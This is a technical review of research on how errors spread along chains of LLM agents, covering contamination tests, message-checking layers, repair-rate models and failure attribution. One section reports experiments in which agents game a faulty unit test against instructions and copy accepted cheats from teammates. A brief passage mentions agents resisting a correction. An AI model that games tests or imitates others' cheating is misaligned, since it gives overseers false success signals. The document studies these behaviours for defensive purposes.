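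The researchers derive an early-warning rule from this model. A small error should grow if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the matrix that records which agents read which. For five agents, $\rho(A)$ is 4 if everyone reads everyone else, 2 in a two-way star, and 0 in a one-way chain. The rule therefore predicts no growth in a one-way chain, although the codeword reached 92% of the agents in one. The rule tests whether an error can keep growing by going round in loops, which a chain doesn't have. An error can still reach the end of a chain in one pass, so a low value doesn't show that a simple pipeline is safe.

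Xie and colleagues argue that late corrections are harder, but their evidence is weak. The agents had produced one round of contaminated work when the researchers intervened at step 2, and 3.9 rounds by step 6. That number would rise with any delay, whether or not the agents resisted the correction. The four-day search in the AI Village is better evidence of resistance, though it is a single case.

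### A layer that checks messages

*From Spark to Fire* also describes software that sits between the agents and checks each message before delivering it:

1. A small model splits the message into single claims.
2. The software compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on those that follow from the record and blocks those that contradict it.
3. It treats every other claim as uncertain, and either passes it on with a warning or looks for evidence, depending on the setting.
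4. If it has blocked anything, it returns the message to the sender with the reason and asks for a new version.

The researchers tested the layer on three frameworks by inserting false claims, many of them worded to be persuasive. The table gives the share of runs that produced a usable result without the false claim.

| Method | Treatment of uncertain claims | Clean, usable results | Tokens per clean result |
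|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | – | 32% | 12,700 |
| Layer, fast setting | Passes them on with a warning | 88% | 21,200 |
| Layer, balanced setting | Checks those from central agents | 91% | 30,800 |
| Layer, strict setting | Checks all of them | 93% | 57,600 |

The fast setting gives most of the benefit for well under half the tokens of the strict one. Blocking false claims was essential, because checking alone barely helped. When Xie and colleagues left the checks in place but let the false claims through, only 3.1% of final outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no layer at all.

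The layer needs something to check against. The researchers used a knowledge base they had built themselves, and a deployer whose agents discuss last week's sales would need an equivalent. Another experiment tested checks at each handoff to find where checking helps most.

### When later agents correct the error

Errors do not always spread. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They planted no errors in their main test. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. They split every answer into individual claims and scored each from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a judge model.

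In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Matching claims between successive answers shows what happened to them:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| It became less wrong | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| It stayed as wrong as before | 24.7% | 17.9% |
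| It became more wrong | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| The next agent deleted it | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| A correct claim became wrong or disappeared | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| It changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Corrections clearly outnumbered errors that got worse, but factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Some of the apparent improvement came from deleting claims, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer unsupported ones.

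The fall could also reflect a change of model as much as correction by later agents, because each model seems to have kept the same position throughout. Llama 3 70B's average score over the whole test is identical to the third agent's, which implies that Llama always went last, and the same reasoning puts GPT-5.3 first and DeepSeek-V3 second. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, the final score ranged from 0.263 with Llama last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Even the higher score was below the single-agent score of 0.417, so some of the improvement does not depend on having Llama last.

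Unlike the agents in Xie and colleagues' test, which accepted the notice, these agents corrected many errors, probably in part because they could answer the question themselves. They still had the original question, and a model's training covers a good deal about photosynthesis. Most business chains depend on facts that training doesn't cover, such as a company's data sources or last quarter's sales, and downstream agents often receive only the upstream agent's version of those facts.

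A second model may make the same mistakes as the first, even where it could answer correctly. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim et al., which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### How the arrangement changes the result

How far an error spreads can depend heavily on which agent has it. Xie and colleagues repeated their test of the false notice in two frameworks where a coordinator hands out work. When the coordinator had the notice, it spread to 100% of the team in both frameworks. When a worker had it, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A decline in a coordinator therefore deserves more urgent attention than the same decline in a worker, at least in teams like these.

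*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious comparison of ways to arrange agents. The team, which is not the one that compared 350 models, tested nine models on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair, and tried to give each arrangement the same computing budget. People often quote the finding that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times with a central coordinator, but this comparison is easy to misread.

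| Arrangement | Success rate | Error rate relative to a single agent | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined without comparison | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Coordinator that checks and combines | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

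Kim and colleagues describe the last column as errors in their introduction, but they define it as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens the agents produced. The third column, derived from the average success rates, shows that independent agents failed only 18% more often than a single agent. Their own estimate of this ratio is about 1.1 to 1.3. Their amplification factor also did not significantly predict success after they controlled for other differences (p = 0.658). It is hard to interpret because they record no coordination failures among the independent agents, which never communicate. Those agents work side by side, so the result provides little evidence about chains, and none of the five arrangements is a simple chain.

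The study gives some evidence that agents can catch one another's errors. Groups of agents that checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. Groups of independent agents made slightly more errors than a single agent. Agents left out something established earlier at a rate of 8.3% when they had a coordinator and 24.1% when they worked independently.

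Whether a coordinator helps overall depends on the task. It raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research different parts of the question at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, it lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute much of that drop to agents using up a limited budget on messages, so spreading errors don't explain all of it.

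More communication between agents also creates more opportunities for error. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 1.8% with only a coordinator and 12.4% when agents could also write to each other directly. Kim and colleagues based their error categories on a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, which, as Xie and colleagues summarise it, drew on more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and identified 14 kinds of failure. These fall under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the task. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions were recurring causes. Many failures in a chain of agents therefore begin with how someone set it up, and would occur even if no agent's reasoning had declined.

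### How a bad habit spreads

Agents can also copy each other's methods. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick it up from one another. The tasks were programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

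When GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents running on it into teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's last submission and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted.

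One example was enough to change most models' behaviour:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy such cheats, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

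Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. The file gave agents a method for cheating as well as permission, and a "rejected" label leaves the method visible. It would be sensible to remove rejected shortcuts from whatever other agents read.

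Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, even when its file was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had also been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, so a new session removed most of the difference.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and nothing in the networks was labelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

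Honest work always failed in these experiments, so the rates of cheating are much higher than a deployer should expect on ordinary tasks. But this kind of cheating is hard to detect from the success rate, which goes up if agents learn from each other to write code that fools the tests.

### Planted errors and natural decline

Planting an error shows how far it can spread, but not how often a real agent would make it or whether a declining agent's mistakes would look like it. Real mistakes might spread less easily than planted ones, or more easily. Xie and colleagues' notice had the authority of a standing instruction, which most real mistakes lack. But Vaid found that agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Models may be more likely to accept a mistake written in a model's own style than one made up by a researcher.

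The errors in Jamshidi and colleagues' main test arose naturally, but the models stayed the same throughout. None of these experiments follows an agent that gets gradually worse while others rely on it. Such an agent might send more wrong messages, and a new fault might also make it repeat the same mistake. A downstream agent would then find several messages that agree with one another instead of a single odd one. Shorter replies may also leave out the sources and warnings that used to let the next agent notice a problem.

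The cases from live systems show natural errors spreading, but they too concern single faults. The search in the AI Village began with one invented list. In the client-assessment system that Pandey describes, one wrong match between records misled every later step. Anthropic's and OpenAI's investigations document declines that lasted for days or weeks, but they do not follow the affected products' output into customers' chains. To trace a decline that far, a deployer would need to have kept every message passed between agents, along with the version of the agent that wrote it.

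## Estimating what an upstream decline costs

Before an upstream decline happens, a deployer can estimate how much it would worsen the final output. In the market-briefing chain, where a researcher agent passes figures to an analyst, the estimate depends on the analyst's repair rate and harm rate. The repair rate is the share of wrong inputs for which the analyst still produces a right output. The harm rate is the share of right inputs for which it produces a wrong one.

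### A model with two agents

If the researcher's output is right with probability $q$, the analyst's output is right with probability

$$qa + (1-q)b,$$

where $a$ is one minus the analyst's harm rate and $b$ is its repair rate. The first term covers right figures that the analyst handles correctly, and the second covers wrong figures that it puts right.

Suppose the analyst's harm rate is 8%, so $a = 0.92$, and the researcher's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

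| Analyst's repair rate | Final accuracy before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 88.2% | 80.5% | 7.7 points |
| 60% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 3.2 points |

If upstream accuracy falls by $\delta$, final accuracy falls by $\delta(a-b)$. With the lower repair rate, 77% of the researcher's decline reaches the analyst's output, and with the higher one, 32% does. At 3,000 tasks a day, a decline of 10 percentage points in the researcher's accuracy therefore adds 231 wrong final answers a day with the lower repair rate and 96 with the higher one.

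We now add a writer with the same rates as the first analyst ($a = 0.92$, $b = 0.15$). The last column is calculated from unrounded values.

| Output of | Accuracy before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 95.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| Analyst | 88.2% | 80.5% | 7.7 points |
| Writer | 82.9% | 76.9% | 5.9 points |

The writer makes the chain less sensitive to the researcher's decline but also less accurate, because it introduces more errors than it corrects. In a very long chain of such agents, accuracy would approach $b/(1-a+b)$, or about 65%, however accurate the researcher was.

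The calculation assumes that the writer's success depends only on whether the analyst was right. If the writer also sees the researcher's figures, it is simpler to treat all the later agents as one and measure $a$ and $b$ from the researcher's output to the finished briefing.

### Do chains amplify errors?

In the three-agent example, the 10-point decline shrinks at every handoff, although people often say that errors compound along a chain. Reid and colleagues say this of long-term planning, where an early mistake affects every later step. The decline can't grow in this model because $a-b$ is never more than 1, so one extra wrong output from the researcher can spoil at most one briefing. The share of wrong outputs does grow, from 5% after the researcher to 17% after the writer, because each agent adds mistakes of its own.

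Amplification requires something the model leaves out, such as an output that depends on several parts all being right. If a briefing uses ten separate figures, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% per figure lowers the share of error-free briefings from 90% to 74%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that when $n$ agents each handle a separate part and nobody checks the parts, the whole fails at most $n$ times as often as a single part. Kim and colleagues reported an error-amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents, but this factor is not a ratio of failure rates. Their independent agents failed only 18% more often than a single agent, whereas a 17.2-fold rise in failures would take at least 18 agents under the $n$-times limit.

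Several products might also use the researcher's output. If five briefings rely on each figure, ten extra wrong figures a week will cause about 38 extra wrong briefings. The failure rate per briefing rises no faster than before, but somebody has to deal with nearly four extra wrong briefings for each extra wrong figure.

Feedback can make the upstream decline worse. Suppose the analyst's reports go into an archive that the researcher searches, and every two extra wrong reports lead to one extra wrong figure in the next round. The researcher's 10-point decline then grows to about 16 points, and the analyst's output ends up 12.5 points worse.

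A decline may also produce errors that are harder to repair. If the researcher's accuracy drops from 95% to 85% and the analyst's repair rate drops from 60% to 15%, the loss is almost 10 points instead of 3.2. If the repair rate drops to 5%, the loss is 11.5 points. The repair rate could drop if a new fault makes several upstream agents repeat the same mistake, since agents in the model by Xie and colleagues are more likely to adopt a mistake that is repeated.

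The most worrying case may be a fault that affects every agent at once, such as a provider's bad change to a model they all use. If both the researcher's accuracy and the analyst's $a$ fall by 10 points, final accuracy falls by 16. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on questions that require combining several documents. They put wrong information either into an input that all the agents shared or into one agent's input. Averaged over six arrangements of agents, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the shared input was wrong, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent's input was wrong. The agents themselves had not declined, but the comparison suggests that a deployer should worry more about what its agents have in common than about any single handoff.

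### Measuring the rates by error injection

To measure $a$ and $b$, a deployer can put known errors into a chain and compare matched runs, which differ only in whether the error is present:

1. Collect, say, 200 saved outputs from the researcher that people have confirmed are right, on tasks whose final answer is known.
2. Copy each one and add a single error of a kind the researcher really makes, such as last year's revenue in this year's column.
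3. Run the later agents on the original and on the copy, at about the same time and with the same versions, tools and settings. Repeat each run if the budget allows, since agents vary.
4. Grade the final outputs without telling the grader which ones came from an altered copy.
5. Reword some of the originals without changing their meaning and run those as well. If rewording alone lowers the score, the editing accounts for part of the apparent effect of the errors.

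If the chain gets 184 of 200 final answers right from the originals and 30 of 200 from the altered copies, then $a$ is 0.92 and $b$ is 0.15. The 95% margin of error on $a-b$ is about 0.06. A 10-point upstream decline would then lower final accuracy by an estimated 7.7 points, give or take 0.6, which is precise enough for most planning.

To measure the repair rate, the deployer must keep the cases in which the error did no damage. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of failed agent runs built by putting errors into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. That is a sensible way to collect failures, but a repair rate measured on such a collection would be zero because the runs that recovered were left out.

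Measuring the repair rate separately for each kind of error also helps, because a decline may change the mix of errors. Suppose the analyst repairs 15% of the researcher's errors on average but only 5% of mistakes in units. If the decline consists entirely of new mistakes in units, a 10-point fall upstream will cost 8.7 points instead of 7.7.

### Why natural errors may behave differently

Planted errors seem to be easier to spot than natural ones. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested a program that reads the record of a failed run and tries to find the step where it went wrong. On runs by Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinator directs several agents, the program found the exact step in 81% of runs with a planted error but in only 31% of natural failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for another program, 90.9% against 27.1%.

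Both comparisons exaggerate the difference, because the natural Magentic-One runs were much longer on average, and Duan and colleagues had 6,257 planted failures to train on but only 218 natural ones. But these imbalances don't easily explain another result. After the researchers hid the content words in each record, the program could still find 86.8% of the planted errors, so it must have been relying largely on form and phrasing rather than on the content of the errors.

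If downstream agents notice planted errors more easily than natural ones, error injection will overestimate how often they repair errors and underestimate the harm from an upstream decline. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than planted ones, which suggests the same bias.

Natural errors also tend to occur on hard tasks, where the analyst might fail even with the right figures. A deployer can allow for this by taking tasks on which the researcher made a real error, having a person correct the researcher's output, and running the later agents on both versions. If they succeed on 20% of the tasks with the original output and 75% with the corrected one, the errors lower the success rate on those tasks by 55 points, compared with 77 in the planted example. Correcting outputs by hand is slow, but even 50 cases would show whether the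 estimate from planted errors was badly wrong.

### Repair rates in a planner, executor and critic chain

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, counted repairs and harms in a chain of three agents that answered multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and solved the question, and a critic reviewed both. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all old models now, on 673 questions from three benchmarks.

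The published repair rates range from 1.3% to 10.0%, and the harm rates from 0.25% to 1.9%. Barrak calculated the repair rates by dividing the number of repairs by all tasks, including the many on which the previous answer was already right, whereas a repair rate in the sense used here divides by wrong inputs only. Dividing by all tasks makes it look as if the later agents hardly ever fixed anything, which is how Reid and colleagues summarise the study.

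Enough data is public to redo the calculation for AGIEval, a set of 263 exam questions. The rates correspond to whole numbers of AGIEval runs, although Barrak describes them as combined across all experiments. These run counts also account exactly for the drop from 377 wrong answers by the planner to 228 wrong final answers.

| Agent | Wrong inputs | Repaired | Right inputs | Harmed | Accuracy of its output |
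|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | – | 82.1% |
| Executor | 377 | 101 (27%) | 1,727 | 11 (0.6%) | 86.4% |
| Critic | 287 | 78 (27%) | 1,817 | 19 (1.0%) | 89.2% |

At these rates, a 10-point fall in the planner's accuracy would lower final accuracy by about 5.2 points. Accuracy rose along the chain because the later agents rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The averages hide large differences between models. As executor, Claude made 79 of the 101 repairs. GPT-4o made only 12, although in one arrangement it also followed a GPT-4o planner, the least accurate of the three. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, GPT-4o planners were wrong 28.6% of the time, and so were the final answers when GPT-4o filled the other two roles. When Claude was the executor and Gemini the critic after a GPT-4o planner, 19.4% of final answers were wrong. An agent may therefore repair very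 few of the previous agent's errors when both run on the same model.

Repair rates also depend on the type of task. Across all eight arrangements, the later agents reduced the number of wrong answers by about 40% on AGIEval but only about 10% on LogiQA. Every agent saw the original question, as in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, so repair rates are probably lower where downstream agents do not see it.

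Barrak credits a structured handoff format with raising accuracy by up to 36 points. The largest gain came in a chain of three Claude agents on PythonIO, a set of programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But in the structured chains that began with Claude, the planner was already right 96% of the time before any handoff, compared with 53.5% for Claude answering alone. Most of the gain must therefore have come from how the planner was set up, perhaps its instructions or answer format.

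### Predicting spread from single agents

Testing every possible error in every version of a chain would be expensive. Yu and colleagues developed a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) that measures each agent's response to errors and combines the results:

1. Run the same question twice under the same conditions, once as normal and once with an error inserted.
2. Have a judge model compare the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources, and irrelevance.
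3. For each agent, fit a response matrix that converts a difference in its input into a difference in its output. A second matrix describes how messages from upstream combine to form that input.
4. Multiply the matrices in the order in which the agents run. The result predicts how much an inserted error will change the final output.

Here is an invented example with only two categories, factual errors and invented content. An agent receives an input with a factual difference of 0.5:

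$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.30\\ 0.10\end{pmatrix}$$

The agent's output has a factual difference of 0.30, and the agent has invented some content to go with the error. If a second agent with the same matrix receives this output unchanged, the differences become 0.19 and 0.11. The calculation resembles multiplying 0.77 by 0.77 in the three-agent chain, except that one kind of error can turn into another.

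Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models and compared its predictions with measured susceptibility, meaning the size of the final change relative to the inserted error. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean REPA ranked all the test conditions correctly. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the inserted error without accounting for the agents in between, scored 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It is therefore more useful for deciding which arrangement is most at risk than for estimating the size of the loss.

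The predictions are also about changes in content, not the probability of failure. If an inserted error makes an agent replace one wrong date with another, the content has changed but the answer is no more wrong than before. A deployer who wants to know how many more answers will be wrong still needs $a$ and $b$.

The judge that supplied the scores for these predictions was also told which error the researchers had inserted and instructed not to treat this as evidence, but the information may still have influenced its scores. Yu and colleagues suggest about 100 measurements per agent. Going from five measurements to 100 made their estimates about four to five times as precise, as averaging normally would, so 100 is a compromise between precision and cost, not a threshold.

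### Has an agent declined, or has its input got worse?

If the analyst's accuracy falls from 88.2% to 80.5%, the analyst may not be at fault. The two-agent model shows where to look:

| Situation | Right inputs | Accuracy on right inputs | Accuracy on wrong inputs | Analyst's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 92% | 15% | 88.2% |
| Researcher has declined | 85% | 92% | 15% | 80.5% |
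| Analyst has declined | 95% | 84% | 15% | 80.5% |

The simplest test is to run today's analyst on inputs saved before results got worse. If it does as well as it did then, its new inputs probably caused the decline. Testing on saved inputs is better than comparing live results, because a declining researcher may still get the easy tasks right, which would make the analyst look better than it is.

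REPA includes a diagnostic score for chains with several suspects. It takes the fall in each agent's performance and subtracts the part that falls upstream would explain:

$$r_v = \max\Bigl(0,\;\Delta h_v - \sum_u w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\Bigr)$$

Here $\Delta h_v$ is the fall in agent $v$'s performance, and the sum covers the agents that feed into agent $v$. The weight $w_{vu}$ is the fall in agent $v$'s performance that normally accompanies a one-unit fall in agent $u$'s, and it is fitted on earlier runs. In this invented example, both weights are 0.9.

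| Agent | Fall in performance | Explained by the agent before it | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.30 | – | 0.30 |
| Analyst | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Writer | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The writer's performance has fallen most, but engineers should start with the researcher, which has the largest unexplained fall. In Yu and colleagues' test, the diagnostic score identified the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest fall. The score also cut the false-positive rate from 23% to 5%. But the fault was crude. Yu and colleagues had told the first agent to return a placeholder instead of doing its job, so the judge only had to detect that the work was missing. Nobody has shown that the score can identify an agent whose reasoning has become slightly worse.

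### Tracing a single failure

Another approach is to read the record of a failed run and work out which agent caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have led to success if the run had continued from there.

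Estimation is difficult because a wrong statement usually appears many times in a record. In one run that Guo and colleagues describe, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The later steps that repeat the mistake are just as wrong as the misreading, but only the misreading caused the failure.

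Guo and colleagues' program therefore checks selected handoffs to determine whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. This works well on planted errors, where 59.5% of the steps it flagged as introducing an error in Magentic-One runs were the run's decisive step. On the natural failures in Who&When, the figure was only 11.9%.

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, published the most recent results on Who&When. Their program starts from the final answer and follows handoffs, repeated numbers and names back through the record, then gives a language model a shortened version of the record to judge. The table compares it with Liao and colleagues' method, combining the two parts of the benchmark that they reported separately.

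| Program and model | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, given the task's correct answer | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, not given the answer | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, not given the answer | 52.3% | 23.6% |

A much newer model and access to the correct answer seem to have made little difference, although the two teams' methods also differ in other ways. On long runs, Luo and colleagues' program identifies the wrong agent almost half the time, so its result for any single failure is unreliable.

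Over many failures, even an unreliable program for attributing failures to agents can help show which agent has declined. Suppose four agents each cause 25 failures a week, and then one of them, the researcher, declines and causes 75. If the program is right 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other agents, the number of failures it attributes to the researcher will rise from 25 to 60, and the number for each of the others will rise from 25 to 30.

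Mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because a program that attributes failures to an error's later effects instead of its origin will tend to select agents near the end of the chain. If all its mistakes fall on the last agent, that agent will have the highest count after the decline, with about 62 failures to the researcher's 52. But the researcher's count will have risen by 35 since the previous month, and the last agent's by only 15. The monthly change is therefore a better guide than the total to which agent declined.

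Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether correcting the steps their program identifies as the cause of failure would make the runs succeed. A deployer can check this on a sample of its own failures by correcting the output the program identifies and rerunning the rest of the chain several times. The deployer should also rerun the chain from the uncorrected output, since some failed tasks succeed on a second attempt without correction.

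## Checking outputs at handoffs

A check at a handoff inspects one agent's output before the next agent uses it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested such checks on a chain much like the market-briefing example. A researcher agent extracted figures from companies' financial filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer looked for internal contradictions. Each agent saw only the previous agent's output.

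They took 140 questions about real filings, with known answers, from FinanceBench and planted 346 errors in the researcher's output. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. After each agent, GPT-4o judged the output without access to the filings, and a program separately compared the numbers with reference figures.

| Output of | Errors found by the judge | By the program | By either |
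|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge could only check whether a number was plausible. In Singh and Pawar's example, costs of $71.2 billion replace the true $63.1 billion. The false figure is believable for a company the size of Boeing, and it looks better supported once the writer has attributed the increase to supply-chain disruptions. Stronger judges helped, but the best model Singh and Pawar tried, Qwen3.5-397B, found only 87.0% of the errors in the researcher's raw figures.

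They then ran three versions of a second chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program again checked numbers against reference figures. At each handoff, it attached a correction to any wrong number, with an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figure.

| | No check | Check after the last agent | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
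| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The handoff checks added only about 0.9 seconds per report, but quality fell. Singh and Pawar attribute this mainly to gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the wrong figure was removed but not replaced with the right one. The quality score also measured internal consistency without checking facts, so reports earned no credit for correct numbers. The size of the drop is uncertain. The scores of the first two versions differ by 0.28 even though no check altered the text in either, which suggests that the score varies a good deal by chance.

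### Was it the timing?

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether a deployer checks at all. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. The survival rates of 60.7% and 58.4% therefore come from effectively the same unchecked chain, run twice. A fair comparison would have sent the finished report back to the writer with the right figures. In the first experiment, the program found about two thirds of the errors in the reviewer's output, so a final check that could correct errors might have removed many of them.

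The checks also used reference figures from the benchmark and, in the first experiment, from the researcher's unaltered output. A deployer that had these figures would have little need for the researcher. Deployers could more realistically compare figures with the original filings, but this works less well when the filing is a scanned table or the number appears in several places.

They also advise against running a check at the last handoff, because theirs caught only 10.7% of errors. But that is apparently a percentage of all 346 errors, most of which were no longer present by that point.

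| Check | Errors still in the text | Caught, as a share of all 346 | Caught, as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The third check was weaker than the others, but it had to catch the errors that the first two had missed, which were presumably harder to match with a reference figure.

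In the same table, the second and third checks raised the total caught by only 1.5 points, but the big drop in errors came after the second check repeated the first check's corrections. After the first check, 70.2% of the errors were still in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the unchecked chain. The analyst had evidently ignored many of the corrections, or copied the wrong number alongside the right one. Singh and Pawar did not run a chain with only the first check, so we can't tell how well it would have done alone.

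There is still a good argument for checking early, when claims are easier to verify. A revenue figure is easy to compare with a filing. Checking a growth rate requires finding both numbers behind it, and checking "sudden stagnation" requires first deciding what the phrase means.

### What each kind of check catches

In the market-briefing chain, a deployer could use any of five checks.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
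|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | A missing source, revenue in the wrong units, a growth rate of 4,000% | Any plausible wrong value | Almost nothing |
| Recomputation | The analyst's arithmetic mistakes | Right arithmetic on wrong figures | Almost nothing, if a program does it |
| Comparison with original sources | Last year's revenue in this year's column | Errors in the source, or the wrong choice of source | Low for numbers, higher for claims in prose |
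| Independent second answer or review | Poor reasoning, omissions, unsupported conclusions | Mistakes that both models make | One or more extra model runs |
| Human review | Problems that need context or judgement | Whatever a busy person overlooks | Minutes of paid time, and delay |

Rule-based checks catch only some kinds of failure, but they rarely raise false alarms. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested rules about how agents use their tools. The rules raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. They flagged 46% of runs with corrupted context and 44% of those where the agent was looping, but none of the runs with other kinds of planted fault.

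In *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), free checks of this kind accounted for eight of nine corrections. The experiment covered only 47 runs of a small model and mostly tested whether agents stopped sensibly. Without checks, the agent answered none of ten questions because every run hit a limit, while with them it answered eight and declined two.

A source comparison has to reach the source by a different route from the researcher's. If the researcher's search index is stale, a check that uses the same index will confirm the stale figure. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically, using a test that takes few resources but fails along with the shared tool, and a reviewer that takes more but doesn't fail with it. Its results come only from simulations, but the point is easy to apply by having the check open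 the filing itself.

Asking an agent to check its own work is the easiest form of review. According to *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents almost always checked their work without being asked, but they detected only 61% of their errors on average.

A separate reviewer seems to be better value. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 arrangements on seven coding models. When the agent tried to finish, one group reopened its work and asked it to check again. Another group gave the work to a critic, a cheap model that started with a fresh context and could run its own tests.

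| Arrangement | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best self-check at the end | 6.0 points | 6.2 points | About 1.5 to 1.8 times |
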